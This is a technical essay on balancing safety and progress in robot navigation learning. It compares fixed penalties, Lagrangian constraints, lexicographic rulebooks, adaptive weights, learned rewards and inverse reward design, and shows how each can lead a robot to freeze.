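A search that minimises collisions alone will select a parked robot if it ever tries one. Subtracting λ times the number of collisions from the number of completed trips recreates the original weighting problem in the search's own score, because λ acts as a collision penalty. If λ is 10 and every trip by a moving robot ends in an arrival or a crash, the search ranks a parked robot above any policy that crashes on more than about 9% of its trips. That ranking may be right for a finished product, but early in a search it can eliminate every policy that has begun to learn.

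AutoRL's arrival measure avoids this, since a robot can't arrive by standing still. But it gives no credit for stopping safely when the way is blocked. Suppose one policy arrives on 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest, and another arrives on 89% and stops safely on the rest. Tuning for arrivals would select the first, although most operators would want the second.

AutoRL's network search has a different weakness, because it scores each network by its total reward under the weights AutoRL has just found. If the training floor had included a hall as open as the one above, the search would have favoured a network that learned to park.

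## Do constraints work better than penalties?

A designer can set a limit on risk and let the training algorithm find the risk weight, instead of searching for a good one by hand. A limit is easier to choose and check than a weight. But it doesn't give the robot an incentive to move, and some ways of enforcing it can reward the robot for breaking it.

### Choosing a limit instead of a weight

In a constrained decision problem, the robot earns rewards as before, but collisions or time near hazards go into a separate total, called the risk cost here. Training looks for the policy π that solves

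$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected risk cost and d is the limit.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Normally the designer picks the fine and finds out later how often the car crashes. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

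Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind that release, that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce a given level of safety. They also argue that most safety requirements have a point beyond which more safety isn't useful. A limit can express that point, but a penalty on every unit of risk can't.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy with a reward of 90 and a risk cost of 12 to one with a reward of 70 and a risk cost of 5. Limiting the risk cost to 8 allows only the safer policy. A penalty on each unit of risk cost also selects the safer policy if the weight is above 20/7, about 2.9. But if the designer would have accepted a risk cost of 12, a weight of 3 still selects the safer policy and gives up 20 points of reward unnecessarily.

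### A weight that adjusts itself

Most algorithms for these problems still train the robot on a weighted sum, J_R − λJ_C. The weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, changes after each round of training:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

Here Ĵ_C is the risk cost measured in the latest round, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises when the risk cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

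*TRACE* (2026), which concerns robots that follow a moving target, tests this rule with a collision limit of 10%, a starting λ of 5 and an η of 20. With made-up collision rates, three rounds would go like this:

| Round | Collision rate | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20 × (0.30 − 0.10) = +4 | 9 |
| 2 | 20% | 20 × (0.20 − 0.10) = +2 | 11 |
| 3 | 5% | 20 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −1 | 10 |

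The multiplier λ can rise much faster than it falls. A robot that collides in every episode adds 18 to λ per round, but one that never collides subtracts only 2, because its collision rate can't go below zero. Ten rounds at a collision rate of 30% would add 40, which would take 20 collision-free rounds to remove. Meanwhile, the robot trains with an excessive penalty and may learn to stop. A stricter limit makes the recovery slower.

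The multiplier can also fail to enforce the limit. In *TRACE*, training lasted only four rounds of 50 episodes. Afterwards the robot succeeded in about 13% of episodes and collided in 29%, almost three times the limit. Reducing η to 5 gave nearly the same result. At those collision rates, λ would have ended near 20 with the larger η and near 8 with the smaller one, so the penalty's size was probably not the main problem.

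A simpler update can enforce a different limit from the one the designer intended. One experiment in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) raises λ by 0.01 after an episode that breaks the limit and lowers it by 0.01 after any other episode. These steps balance when half of all episodes break the limit, no matter how badly. For them to balance at one episode in ten, the upward step would have to be nine times the downward step.

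### When a fixed penalty acts as a limit

Model predictive controllers, which plan a short way ahead and replan at every step, often use steep penalties instead of hard limits, because hard limits that conflict leave the controller with no plan to follow. Whether the robot still stays within a limit depends on the shape of the penalty.

Suppose a robot's target speed is 2 m/s, but the limit near people is 1 m/s. Its controller minimises (v − 2)², where v is the speed, plus a penalty on any excess over the limit. The table gives the resulting speed.

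| Weight w | Penalty: w × excess | Penalty: w × excess² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 | 1 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| 10 | 1 m/s | 1.09 m/s |
| 100 | 1 m/s | 1.01 m/s |

At the 1 m/s limit, driving slightly faster improves the first term at a rate of 2 points per m/s, which is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit. A linear penalty with a weight above 2 outweighs this gain as soon as the robot exceeds the limit, so the robot stays at the limit. Engineers call this an exact penalty. The squared penalty barely penalizes a small excess, so the robot always drives a little too fast.

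A linear penalty's weight has to exceed the largest multiplier the robot will encounter. If the robot is late and would drive at 5 m/s without the limit, the multiplier is 8, and a linear penalty with a weight of 2 lets it drive at 4 m/s. If it enters the area too fast to slow down in time, no penalty can make it meet the limit, but a large linear one still makes it brake hard.

An exact penalty applies only to risk above the limit, unlike the fixed collision penalties in earlier sections, which apply to every collision.

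### A robot that never moves

Standing still usually satisfies every safety limit. The multiplier λ then falls towards zero, which removes the risk penalty but leaves the rest of the objective unchanged. If the penalties for effort are larger than the reward for arriving, the robot stays put whatever the value of λ. Even if travelling would now score higher, the robot may not learn to travel if its policy has stopped exploring.

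Ray and colleagues tested multipliers on three simulated robots that had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table compares PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without a multiplier. It gives the reward and the number of unsafe steps over the limit, each as a share of the figure for PPO without a multiplier.

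| Robot | Reward with multiplier | Remaining excess |
|---|---|---|
| Point, which turns and drives forwards or backwards | 35% | 5.4% |
| Car, with two driven wheels | 37% | 0.4% |
| Doggo, with four legs | 0% | 2.1% |
| Average of all 18 tests | 24% | 2.6% |

The multiplier nearly enforced the limit, but the robots earned much less reward. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since robots without a limit earned part of their reward by driving through hazards. The loss is harder to justify for Doggo, which learned to walk well without the limit but earned no reward with it. A motionless robot would also earn none. Ray and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking, but they don't say whether the robot stood still.

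Researchers still use later versions of these tests. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses one in which the risk cost in some tasks grows as the robot goes deeper into a hazard, instead of being the same for every unsafe step.

### Collisions and time-outs in recent tests

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on a simulated wheeled robot among eight obstacles. The risk cost was 1 for each step the robot spent within 50 cm of an obstacle. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal, came within 40 cm of an obstacle (counted as a collision), or had taken 300 steps. The time-outs below are the episodes that ended neither at the goal nor in a collision.

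| Method | What it limits | Success | Collision | Time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| TD7 | nothing | 78.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average risk cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 0% |
| RCPO | average risk cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| WCSAC | worst outcomes | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| CVaR-CPO | worst outcomes | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| VIA, the team's own method | worst outcomes | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |

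The constraints didn't make the robot freeze, since every constrained method had fewer time-outs than the two unconstrained methods. But SAC-Lagrangian and CVaR-CPO had more collisions than the unconstrained methods, so adding a constraint did not guarantee safety. The team tested each trained policy on only ten routes. They also ran the rival methods with the same small network and the settings from their original papers, which may not have suited them.

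SAC-Lagrangian crashed on more than a third of its trips, yet its average risk cost was only 3.52. A collision ends the episode, so a robot that drives straight into an obstacle spends only a few steps in the danger zone. The team set a limit of 10 for its own method. Applied to the average risk cost, that limit would have allowed every constrained policy in the table, so a designer who wants few collisions should limit collisions directly.

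Other comparisons are mixed. In the *Agile But Safe* experiments described earlier, an adjusted penalty led to fewer collisions than a fixed one but many more time-outs. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested teams of robots in a narrow gate over 30 runs, and the constrained methods led to far fewer collisions than a method that used only rewards.

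*OASIS* reports that one controller with additional safety constraints reached the goal less often in a crowded scene than a version without them, and that its optimiser failed more often. This may be because the controller's short look-ahead led the robot into places where it could no longer satisfy the constraints within the limits of its motors.

### What an average limit permits

A limit on average risk cost does not control how the risk is spread across trips. A robot could meet the limit of 25 in Safety Gym by spending one episode in 40 entirely inside a hazard and staying out of hazards in the other 39. Control barrier functions prevent this because they apply at every step, but they may leave the robot with no permitted command.

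VIA instead limits the conditional value at risk, which is an average over the worst 10% of trips. When He and colleagues averaged over the worst 90%, which is close to an ordinary average, success fell from 98.3% to 86% and collisions rose from 1.7% to 12%. Caution helped this robot arrive but made the cars that Tang and colleagues trained fail to merge, possibly because the robot mostly failed by crashing, while the cautious cars failed by waiting.

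The table as a whole gives weaker support for limiting the worst outcomes. RCPO limits only the average outcome, yet it had fewer collisions than two of the three methods that limit the worst outcomes.

VIA's published update for λ also doesn't measure the tail directly. It adds the average risk cost to the level that 10% of trips exceed, and compares the sum with the limit. Suppose 92% of trips have no risk cost and the other 8% have a cost of 100. The average is 8 and the level is 0, so the sum is below the limit of 10 and λ falls, even though the worst 10% of trips have an average cost of 80.

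On a physical robot, VIA succeeded in 90% of 500 trials and collided in 8%. This is a good result for a policy trained in simulation, but VIA collided nearly five times as often as it had in simulation.

### Changing the weights before the robot breaks a limit

A multiplier rises only after the robot has broken the limit, which is a problem for a heavy robot that learns in the real world. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, developed a method called ROGER that recalculates the weights at every step, based on how close the robot is to its limits. For a single limit on tilt, the weights are

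$$w_{\text{tilt}}=\min\Big\{\Big(\frac{x}{\tau}\Big)^2,\,1\Big\}\qquad w_{\text{speed}}=1-w_{\text{tilt}}$$

where τ is the limit and x is an estimate of the robot's tilt that allows for random variation. At half the limit, the speed reward keeps 75% of the weight. At 90% of the limit it keeps 19%, and at the limit it keeps none. When the robot steadies itself, the weight on speed recovers at once, while a multiplier would need many rounds to come down.

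The test used a simulated 60 kg four-legged robot that learned to walk forward while keeping its sideways and forward tilt below 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

| Method | Final speed | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | 0.6 m/s | frequent, with tilts above 30° |
| Fixed penalty, tuned by a search | about 0.3 m/s | 3 in 25,000 steps |
| CRPO | about 0.3 m/s | 0 in 25,000 steps |
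| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 in 50,000 steps |

CRPO trains on the reward while the robot meets its limits and on the penalties alone when it doesn't. A method with an ordinary multiplier let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's ROGER was as safe as a well-tuned fixed penalty and about twice as fast. They put the gain at 50%, which doesn't match the speeds they report. They also trained a real robot from scratch in five trials of about an hour each, and it never fell.

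These results are for walking and may not carry over to avoiding obstacles. ROGER works best when the ideal behaviour has almost no penalty, as with keeping the body level. Its developers say it doesn't yet handle limits that depend on the robot's position in the world. If a designer applied the same formula to clearance, a robot would be close to its limit all the way through a narrow doorway, and nearly all the weight would go to the clearance penalty, which would favour backing out.

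### When breaking a limit shrinks the penalties

In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk up to a target on the Moon and reach it with an arm. They enforced limits through termination instead of a Lagrange multiplier. When the robot breaks a limit, it loses its rewards from that step onwards with a probability δ that grows with the violation. The maximum δ is 25% for soft limits, such as walking speed, and 100% for hard ones, such as falling. In practice, the algorithm multiplies those rewards by 1 − δ.

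This factor also shrinks penalties. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for its task and loses 3 for using power. Breaking a soft limit gives a δ of 0.25. In the second line of the table, a small reward for low power, e⁻³ or about 0.05, replaces the power penalty.

| How the objective treats power | Score within the limit | Score when breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0.75 × (−2) = −1.5 |
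| Reward of 0.05 | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 0.75 × 1.05 = 0.79 |

With the penalty, breaking the limit improves the score by half a point. Breaking it is worthwhile whenever the expected total from that step onwards is negative, for the same reason that crashing can be worthwhile when it ends a series of step penalties. If the total is positive, breaking the limit is worthwhile only if it brings some other benefit, such as faster progress. Even then, the robot incurs only part of the penalty for the extra power it uses.

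Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore make every reward zero or positive, so that losing future rewards can never raise the score. But this brings back an older problem, because a robot that stands still collects the full reward for low power and smooth commands at every step. The task reward has to be large enough to make it move.

In 5,000 simulated episodes, the trained robot never broke a hard limit. It exceeded the soft limit on knee torque 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a policy trained without soft limits. But it exceeded the soft limit on walking speed 11.6% of the time, compared with 22.7% without soft limits. At the 0.25 m/s speed limit, the robot needed the full ten-second episode to reach the furthest targets, which were 2.5 metres away. The team describes soft limits as strong preferences rather than guarantees.

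At each step, δ depends only on the worst violation, so a robot that is already breaking one limit badly can break another less severely without extra loss. The team trained three further policies with some or all of the soft limits removed. The comparison shows that the limits changed the robot's behaviour, but not whether making all rewards non-negative helped.

### Spending a fixed amount of risk

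A planner can enforce a limit without turning it into a weighted penalty. Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, give a group of robots a shared risk budget. For each robot, the planner adds up the predicted risk along every partial route and discards any route that exceeds that robot's share. In the earlier three-route example, this search with a budget of 6 would choose route B, which no weight selects.

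The difficult part is dividing the risk budget among the robots. In one of the two methods, the planner sets a weight on risk. Each robot has a candidate route for each of several possible shares of the budget, and it chooses the one with the lowest sum of length and weighted risk. If the robots' combined risk exceeds the budget, the planner raises the weight. If they stay within the budget, it lowers the weight to look for shorter routes. The weight works like a Lagrange multiplier, but the planner adjusts it before the robots set off, while mistakes are still harmless.

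Parimi and Williams tested risk budgets ranging from the lowest their planner could achieve to the risk of the shortest routes. Larger budgets led to shorter trips. A comparison planner with a fixed weight on risk tended to choose the same kind of route regardless of the budget.

Giving each robot a fixed, equal share of the budget failed at every budget, because a robot with a dangerous task couldn't use what the others didn't need. The simpler method, which moves unused budget to robots that need it, succeeded only 74% of the time on a two-dimensional map at the tightest budget, but almost always when the budget was slightly looser. Neither method is guaranteed to find a workable division when one exists.

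The budget limits only predicted risk, so the actual risk can exceed it if the neural network predicting it underestimates a hazard. A shared budget also lets one robot take most of the risk. Parimi and Williams suggest reducing the shared budget if a plan looks too dangerous for one robot, but a separate cap for each robot would address this more directly.

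## Can the trade-off be ranked, adapted to the situation or learned from people?

A designer who doesn't want to commit to one set of weights can rank the criteria, let the weights change with the situation, or infer the objective from people's judgements. Each approach avoids some of the failures described above but can also produce a robot that stands still.

### Ranking the criteria

A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. In *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), one robot plan beats another if it does better on some criterion and ties on every criterion ranked above it. If risk is ranked above time, saved time can never make up for added risk, so the designer has no weight to tune.

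Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving car company nuTonomy used this idea. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule gives a trajectory a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a harm rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook never forbids a trajectory outright, so the car can still choose the least bad one when every available trajectory breaks some rule.

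In one example, an obstacle blocks the car's lane, and the car can choose from four trajectories. A 1 means that the trajectory breaks the rule.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | second shortest |
| c: pass with more room | 0 | 0 | 1 | third shortest |
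| d: pass with even more room | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

If the blockage rule ranks highest, the car takes c when clearance ranks above lane keeping and b when the order is reversed. If the designer forgets the blockage rule and puts lane keeping first, a and b tie on the two remaining rules, so the car takes the shorter path, a, and stays behind the obstacle.

### Why safety first can mean never moving

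Censi and colleagues also sketch a hierarchy for an autonomous taxi, with human safety at the top and progress near the bottom. This works as long as many trajectories tie on safety. If the safety rule measures the energy of predicted collisions, all trajectories without a predicted collision score zero, and the lower rules determine which one is selected.

The ties disappear if the rule measures the probability of a collision instead. Suppose a parked taxi has no chance of hitting anyone and a trip has a one-in-a-billion chance. Strict ranking keeps the taxi parked, however many passengers are waiting. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the general property that an infinitesimal gain on the first priority outweighs a large gain on the second.

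Ranking doesn't remove every weight either. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats the ordinary weighted sum as a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank, and designers can use weighted sums within a rank. In one of nuTonomy's tests, a car had to change lanes near an intersection. The planner added penalties for turning and for changing lanes late, and the chosen path depended on their relative weight. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups, so many rules could still be weighted against others in their group.

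The right order also depends on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, includes a method that starts from a default order and swaps groups of rules when this brings the ranking closer to people's judgements of recorded trajectories.

### A boat with three ranked costs

Shan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Receding Horizon Multi-Objective Planner for Autonomous Surface Vehicles in Urban Waterways*, ranked three costs for Roboat, a small autonomous boat intended for Amsterdam's canals. Risk comes first, then deviation from the heading of a reference path, then distance. The risk at any point is 1 divided by the distance to the nearest obstacle, but it counts only within half a metre of an obstacle. Heading errors of up to 5 degrees count as zero. These cut-offs create ties, which the planner breaks using the lower-ranked costs.

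The table shows how the chosen path changed on one simulated map as the team added costs.

| Costs, in order of priority | Risk | Heading error | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 86.8 | 35.4° | 6.8 m |
| Heading, distance | 78.3 | 19.0° | 7.4 m |
| Risk, heading, distance | 32.7 | 56.4° | 8.1 m |

Putting risk first reduced risk by 62% and added 1.3 metres of travel compared with the shortest path. It also tripled the heading error compared with the middle row. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but the planner would have allowed the same heading error for a tiny reduction in risk.

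A stationary boat more than half a metre from any obstacle would have no risk cost. Roboat still moves because its planner compares only paths that reach the goal, which makes arrival a requirement rather than one of the ranked costs. When two floating containers completely blocked its way in a swimming-pool test, the boat waited until one drifted aside, then finished its trip. But the planner searched only within 1.5 metres of the reference path, so a permanent blockage could have held the boat there indefinitely even if a wider detour existed.

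Shan and colleagues say the method needs little tuning beyond the order of the costs. But the half-metre cut-off also matters a great deal, because a larger one would leave fewer ties and risk would determine more of the route.

### Ranking within a tolerance

A designer can let the planner consider speed as well as risk by treating small differences in risk as ties. Suppose staying put has no risk, a detour has a 0.1% chance of a collision and the direct route has a 1% chance. Under strict ranking, the robot stays put. If the planner instead accepts any option within 0.2 percentage points of the safest, then picks the fastest one that reaches the goal, it takes the detour. With a tolerance of 2 points, it takes the direct route. The tolerance controls the trade-off just as a weight would, but an operator can judge a tolerance more easily.

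The tolerance has to be an absolute amount. Shan and colleagues mention a variant that lets a higher-ranked cost exceed its best value by a small percentage. If the best value is zero because the robot can stand still, any percentage of it is also zero, so the variant allows no tolerance.

Ranking the goal first with a threshold can also fail. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.9, and any value above 0.5 counts as good enough. Five steps from the goal, the value is 0.59. Staying put for one step lowers it to 0.53, which still passes the threshold. If the next criterion is avoiding hazards, the robot stays put. The 0.53 is correct only if the robot sets off at the next step, but the same reasoning then leads it to stay put again.

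*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses failure to reach the goal and a subtler problem. In its maze, a robot meets four rows of bad tiles, some worse than others, and bypassing any row takes two extra steps. The robot should bypass the worse tiles and cross the milder ones, but neither of the paper's two thresholding methods can produce this behaviour. Whether the robot avoids bad tiles depends on whether its estimated value has passed the threshold, and this changes as the robot gets closer to the goal.

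Ranking can also settle conflicts between safety requirements. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) describes relaxing a lower-priority requirement only after satisfying the higher ones as well as possible. In the earlier example of a robot between two people, the robot had to move at 0.42 m/s or more to protect the person behind it and at 0.18 m/s or less to protect the person in front. If the person in front ranks first, the robot moves at 0.18 m/s and misses the other person's requirement by 0.24 m/s. The risk-adaptive method set the speed at 0.3 m/s, which misses each requirement by 0.12 m/s. Splitting the shortfall evenly between two pedestrians is easier to defend than ranking one above the other.

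*Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2023) applies a tolerance to learned policies for a four-legged robot. It groups the rewards into reaching the target, controlled movement and style. Training pursues variety only when each group keeps a set share of the value that an expert policy achieves. Lagrange multipliers enforce these shares.

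Within the movement and style groups, they multiply the terms instead of adding them. In the movement group, a motionless robot scores 1 on smoothness, contact, torque and tilt. If it scores 0.1 for not stalling, adding the five terms gives 4.1 out of 5, but multiplying them gives 0.1 out of 1. A robot that stands still far from its target therefore can't make up for stalling with perfect scores elsewhere. But if the expert policy itself barely moves, a threshold set as a share of its target score will be very low.

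### Weights that depend on the robot's state

Another option is to change the weights as conditions change. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* does this for a robot that balances on two wheels. Driving forwards and staying upright both use the same motors, so they can conflict. The training reward is

$$r=\beta\,r_{\text{balance}}+(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{navigation}}+r_{\text{safety}}\qquad \beta=\min\!\Big(\frac{2|\theta|}{\pi},1\Big)$$

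where θ is the robot's forward or backward tilt in radians. The more the robot tilts, the more balance counts. The formula shapes the reward during training only, and the finished policy runs without it.

The coefficient β is small in normal driving. The real robot's average tilt was 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, which gives a β of 0.03. β reaches 1 only when the robot lies flat. In the one-third of training updates with the least tilt, the balance reward pushed the policy 36 times as hard as the navigation reward did, before weighting. With equal weights, balance would therefore dominate whenever the robot was upright, which could discourage it from setting off. A β of about 0.03 makes the two pushes roughly equal.

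The table compares success rates for four ways of setting the coefficient.

| How training sets β | Fixed map | Hardest map |
|---|---|---|
| Formula based on tilt | 98% | 95% |
| One value for all states, adjusted to recent progress | 0%, all time-outs | 0%, all time-outs |
| Policy chooses it | 0%, all time-outs | 0%, all time-outs |
| Policy's choice, mapped by state | 57% | 74% |

When the policy set its own coefficient, the robot still had 99% to 100% of the distance to go at the end of its failed episodes. This may be because the policy could put all the weight on the balance term, which gives up to 1 point per step for standing upright.

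The tilt formula has a milder version of the same weakness, because the robot controls its tilt. For very small tilts, the balance penalty barely changes while β rises steadily, so a slight lean scores better than standing upright whenever navigation earns less than 1 point per step, ignoring the effort and movement involved. Collision penalties are part of the navigation reward, so a robot tilted at 45 degrees loses only half as much for hitting something. The weakness caused no visible trouble here because the trained robot stayed close to upright. It could cause trouble in another design, for example if the weight on the goal term fell near obstacles and the robot could reduce a penalty by moving closer to them.

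The comparison also leaves out a fixed coefficient of about 0.03 or 0.05, so the results show that this formula works well, but not how much of the benefit comes from changing the weight with the state.

### Letting a user change the weights

A policy can also take the weights as an input, much as Tang and colleagues' cars took a level of caution. With several adjustable weights, a user can change the robot's overall driving style without retraining it.

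Few people can express their preferences as numbers. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn requests into weights for the robot's objectives. One model describes the scene from the robot's camera, including the type of room, the lighting and whether people are present. Another turns a request into a written rule and stores it, so that the user can read and edit it. A third combines the scene description with the stored rules to produce weights for efficiency, speed, and distance from people and objects. A separate navigation policy drives the robot, so a slow answer from a language model doesn't delay the controls.

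They tested the system in a user study and on real robots indoors, and report that it reliably captured what users meant and changed the robot's behaviour accordingly. They call the framework preliminary.

Users can't ask the robot to ignore its goal or to collide with things, because the software treats those rules as non-negotiable. This restricts what users may request but doesn't guarantee what the robot will do. The policy still learned from a weighted sum, so a large enough weight on distance from people can outweigh reaching the goal. One of the example requests is to stay further away from people in crowded areas, which is where earlier planners froze. Adjusting the weights doesn't remove the geometric limit either, so users still can't get route B from the earlier example.

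### Learning a reward from answers

A team can fit a reward to people's judgements instead of choosing weights. HALO, a method by Seneviratne and colleagues, starts from camera recordings of robots driven by remote control. For each frame, annotators answer five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot can turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it is in danger or behaving badly.

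The software then ranks 25 combinations of speed and turning rate, with the driver's recorded action at the top. The answers determine how quickly the scores fall off in each direction. If an annotator reports danger, a slower action with a sharper turn replaces the recorded one. A neural network learns to give each action i a reward θᵢ that makes these rankings likely under the Plackett–Luce model:

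$$P(\text{ranking})=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n}e^{\theta_k}}$$

where action 1 is ranked highest. The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the actions, then the best of those left. If three actions have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model gives their correct order a probability of about 49%.

Adding 5 to all three rewards leaves that probability unchanged, so a ranking within one scene can't show how many metres of progress a comfortable manoeuvre is worth. Extra training terms set the scale, but they take it from scores given by the designers' own formula. The learned reward also leaves out the goal. The team therefore adds it to the hand-written penalties for distance and heading, with a hand-set weight of 1/5, which leaves a smaller version of the original weighting problem.

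The table gives successful trials out of ten on a real wheeled robot. The planner is a conventional one that compares short simulated paths.

| Method | Outdoor crosswalk | Low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the hand-written reward | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Planner with lidar | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Planner with the learned reward | 7 | 7 | 4 |

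The learned reward greatly improved the policy, but the published formula also drops the smoothness term, so the gain may not come entirely from people's judgements. For the planner, the learned reward helped in the glass hallway and hurt elsewhere, and each version succeeded in 18 of 30 trials.

The robot's failures were also hard to explain. Seneviratne and colleagues report that it sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle left the camera's view. It also accounted poorly for its own width, because the training data came from robots of different sizes.

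### What people's judgements miss

Recordings of people driving robots contain few failures because people drive carefully. Seneviratne and colleagues found that almost all the existing recordings showed successful driving, so they added about 100 short clips that end just before a collision or other unsafe behaviour. This is sensible, but the clips cover only the dangers the team thought to record.

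Recording more ordinary driving is a slow way to collect examples of serious hazards. If one trip in 1,000 involves a serious hazard, there is a 5% chance that 3,000 recorded trips contain none. In that case, the data provide no evidence about the hazard, and the value a fitted reward assigns to it depends on the hazard's resemblance to other scenes.

Rankings also don't show how bad an outcome is. An annotator may answer that the robot can't turn left because of a hedge, or because of a flight of stairs. HALO gives the leftward actions a low score in both cases, although the hedge would only scratch the robot and a fall down the stairs would destroy it. The question about danger doesn't distinguish the two cases either if the robot was driving safely straight ahead in the recording. A designer who needs the robot to treat stairs differently has to add that information, for example as a limit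 or a separate penalty.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from the reward that a designer wrote and asks what else the designer might have meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them. If w\* is the true set of weights and w̃ is the written one, the probability of writing w̃ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*})\propto e^{\,k\,V(\tilde w,\,w^{*})}$$

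Here V is the average true score of a robot that follows w̃ in the test environment, and k reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w\*.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot then encounters lava. No test involved lava, so the written reward is equally consistent with a true reward that penalizes lava heavily and one that doesn't penalize it at all. The robot should therefore be unsure about lava, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero.

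In simulated grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test map, robots that used this reasoning and planned cautiously entered lava less often than robots that optimized the written reward as given. The method did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. If the classifier mistakes lava for the target, the robot receives a confident label and has less reason to be careful.

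### How caution about the reward becomes inaction

The caution comes from planning for the worst case. The software draws a sample of plausible rewards and chooses the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists variants, including taking the worst case separately for each state and comparing each state with a reference point.

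If the reference point is staying at the start, standing still scores zero under every candidate reward, and the robot sets off only if the trip scores above zero under all of them. Suppose 1% of plausible rewards would score a trip below zero. With 100 sampled rewards, there is a 37% chance that none of them does, and with 500 the chance is below 1%. Drawing more samples therefore makes the robot less likely to set off, although its uncertainty hasn't changed.

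Taking the worst case separately for each state is even stricter. Suppose a trip earns 10 points for arriving and crosses two unfamiliar surfaces, X and Y. One candidate reward subtracts 8 points for X only, and another subtracts 8 points for Y only. The whole trip scores 2 under either candidate, so the robot should go. But if the planner picks the worst candidate for each surface, it subtracts 8 points twice, so the trip scores −6 and the robot stays where it is.

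Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the state-by-state version much more robust in their grid worlds, partly because a small sample of rewards is enough to include a bad value for each type of terrain. Results were best when they used typical behaviour from the training environment, instead of the starting position, as the reference point. An unsure robot then falls back on familiar routes, which usually still existed in their tests.

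They acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, and expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be key. In the example above, one answer confirming that X is harmless would raise the worst-case score from −6 to 2, and the robot would set off.

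## How can a bad trade-off be detected before and after deployment?

A team that tracks only collisions can raise a penalty so high that the robot freezes, then conclude from the lack of collisions that the robot has become safer.

### What a collision rate can hide

Suppose a team gives three policies 1,000 trips each, and counts a trip as begun when the robot leaves its starting point.

| Policy | Trips begun | Arrivals | Collisions | Time-outs | Collisions per 100 trips begun |
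|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,000 | 950 | 20 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Hesitant | 520 | 500 | 20 | 480 | 3.8 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | undefined |

The steady and hesitant policies both collide on 2% of trips, but that figure includes trips the hesitant policy never starts. The hesitant policy is nearly twice as likely as the steady one to crash on the trips it does start, and it arrives about half as often.

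Reporting arrivals, collisions and time-outs separately shows the difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends these three among 19 measures, which also include the time a robot spends nearly stationary, its smallest distance from a person, and the time other cooperating agents take to reach their goals.

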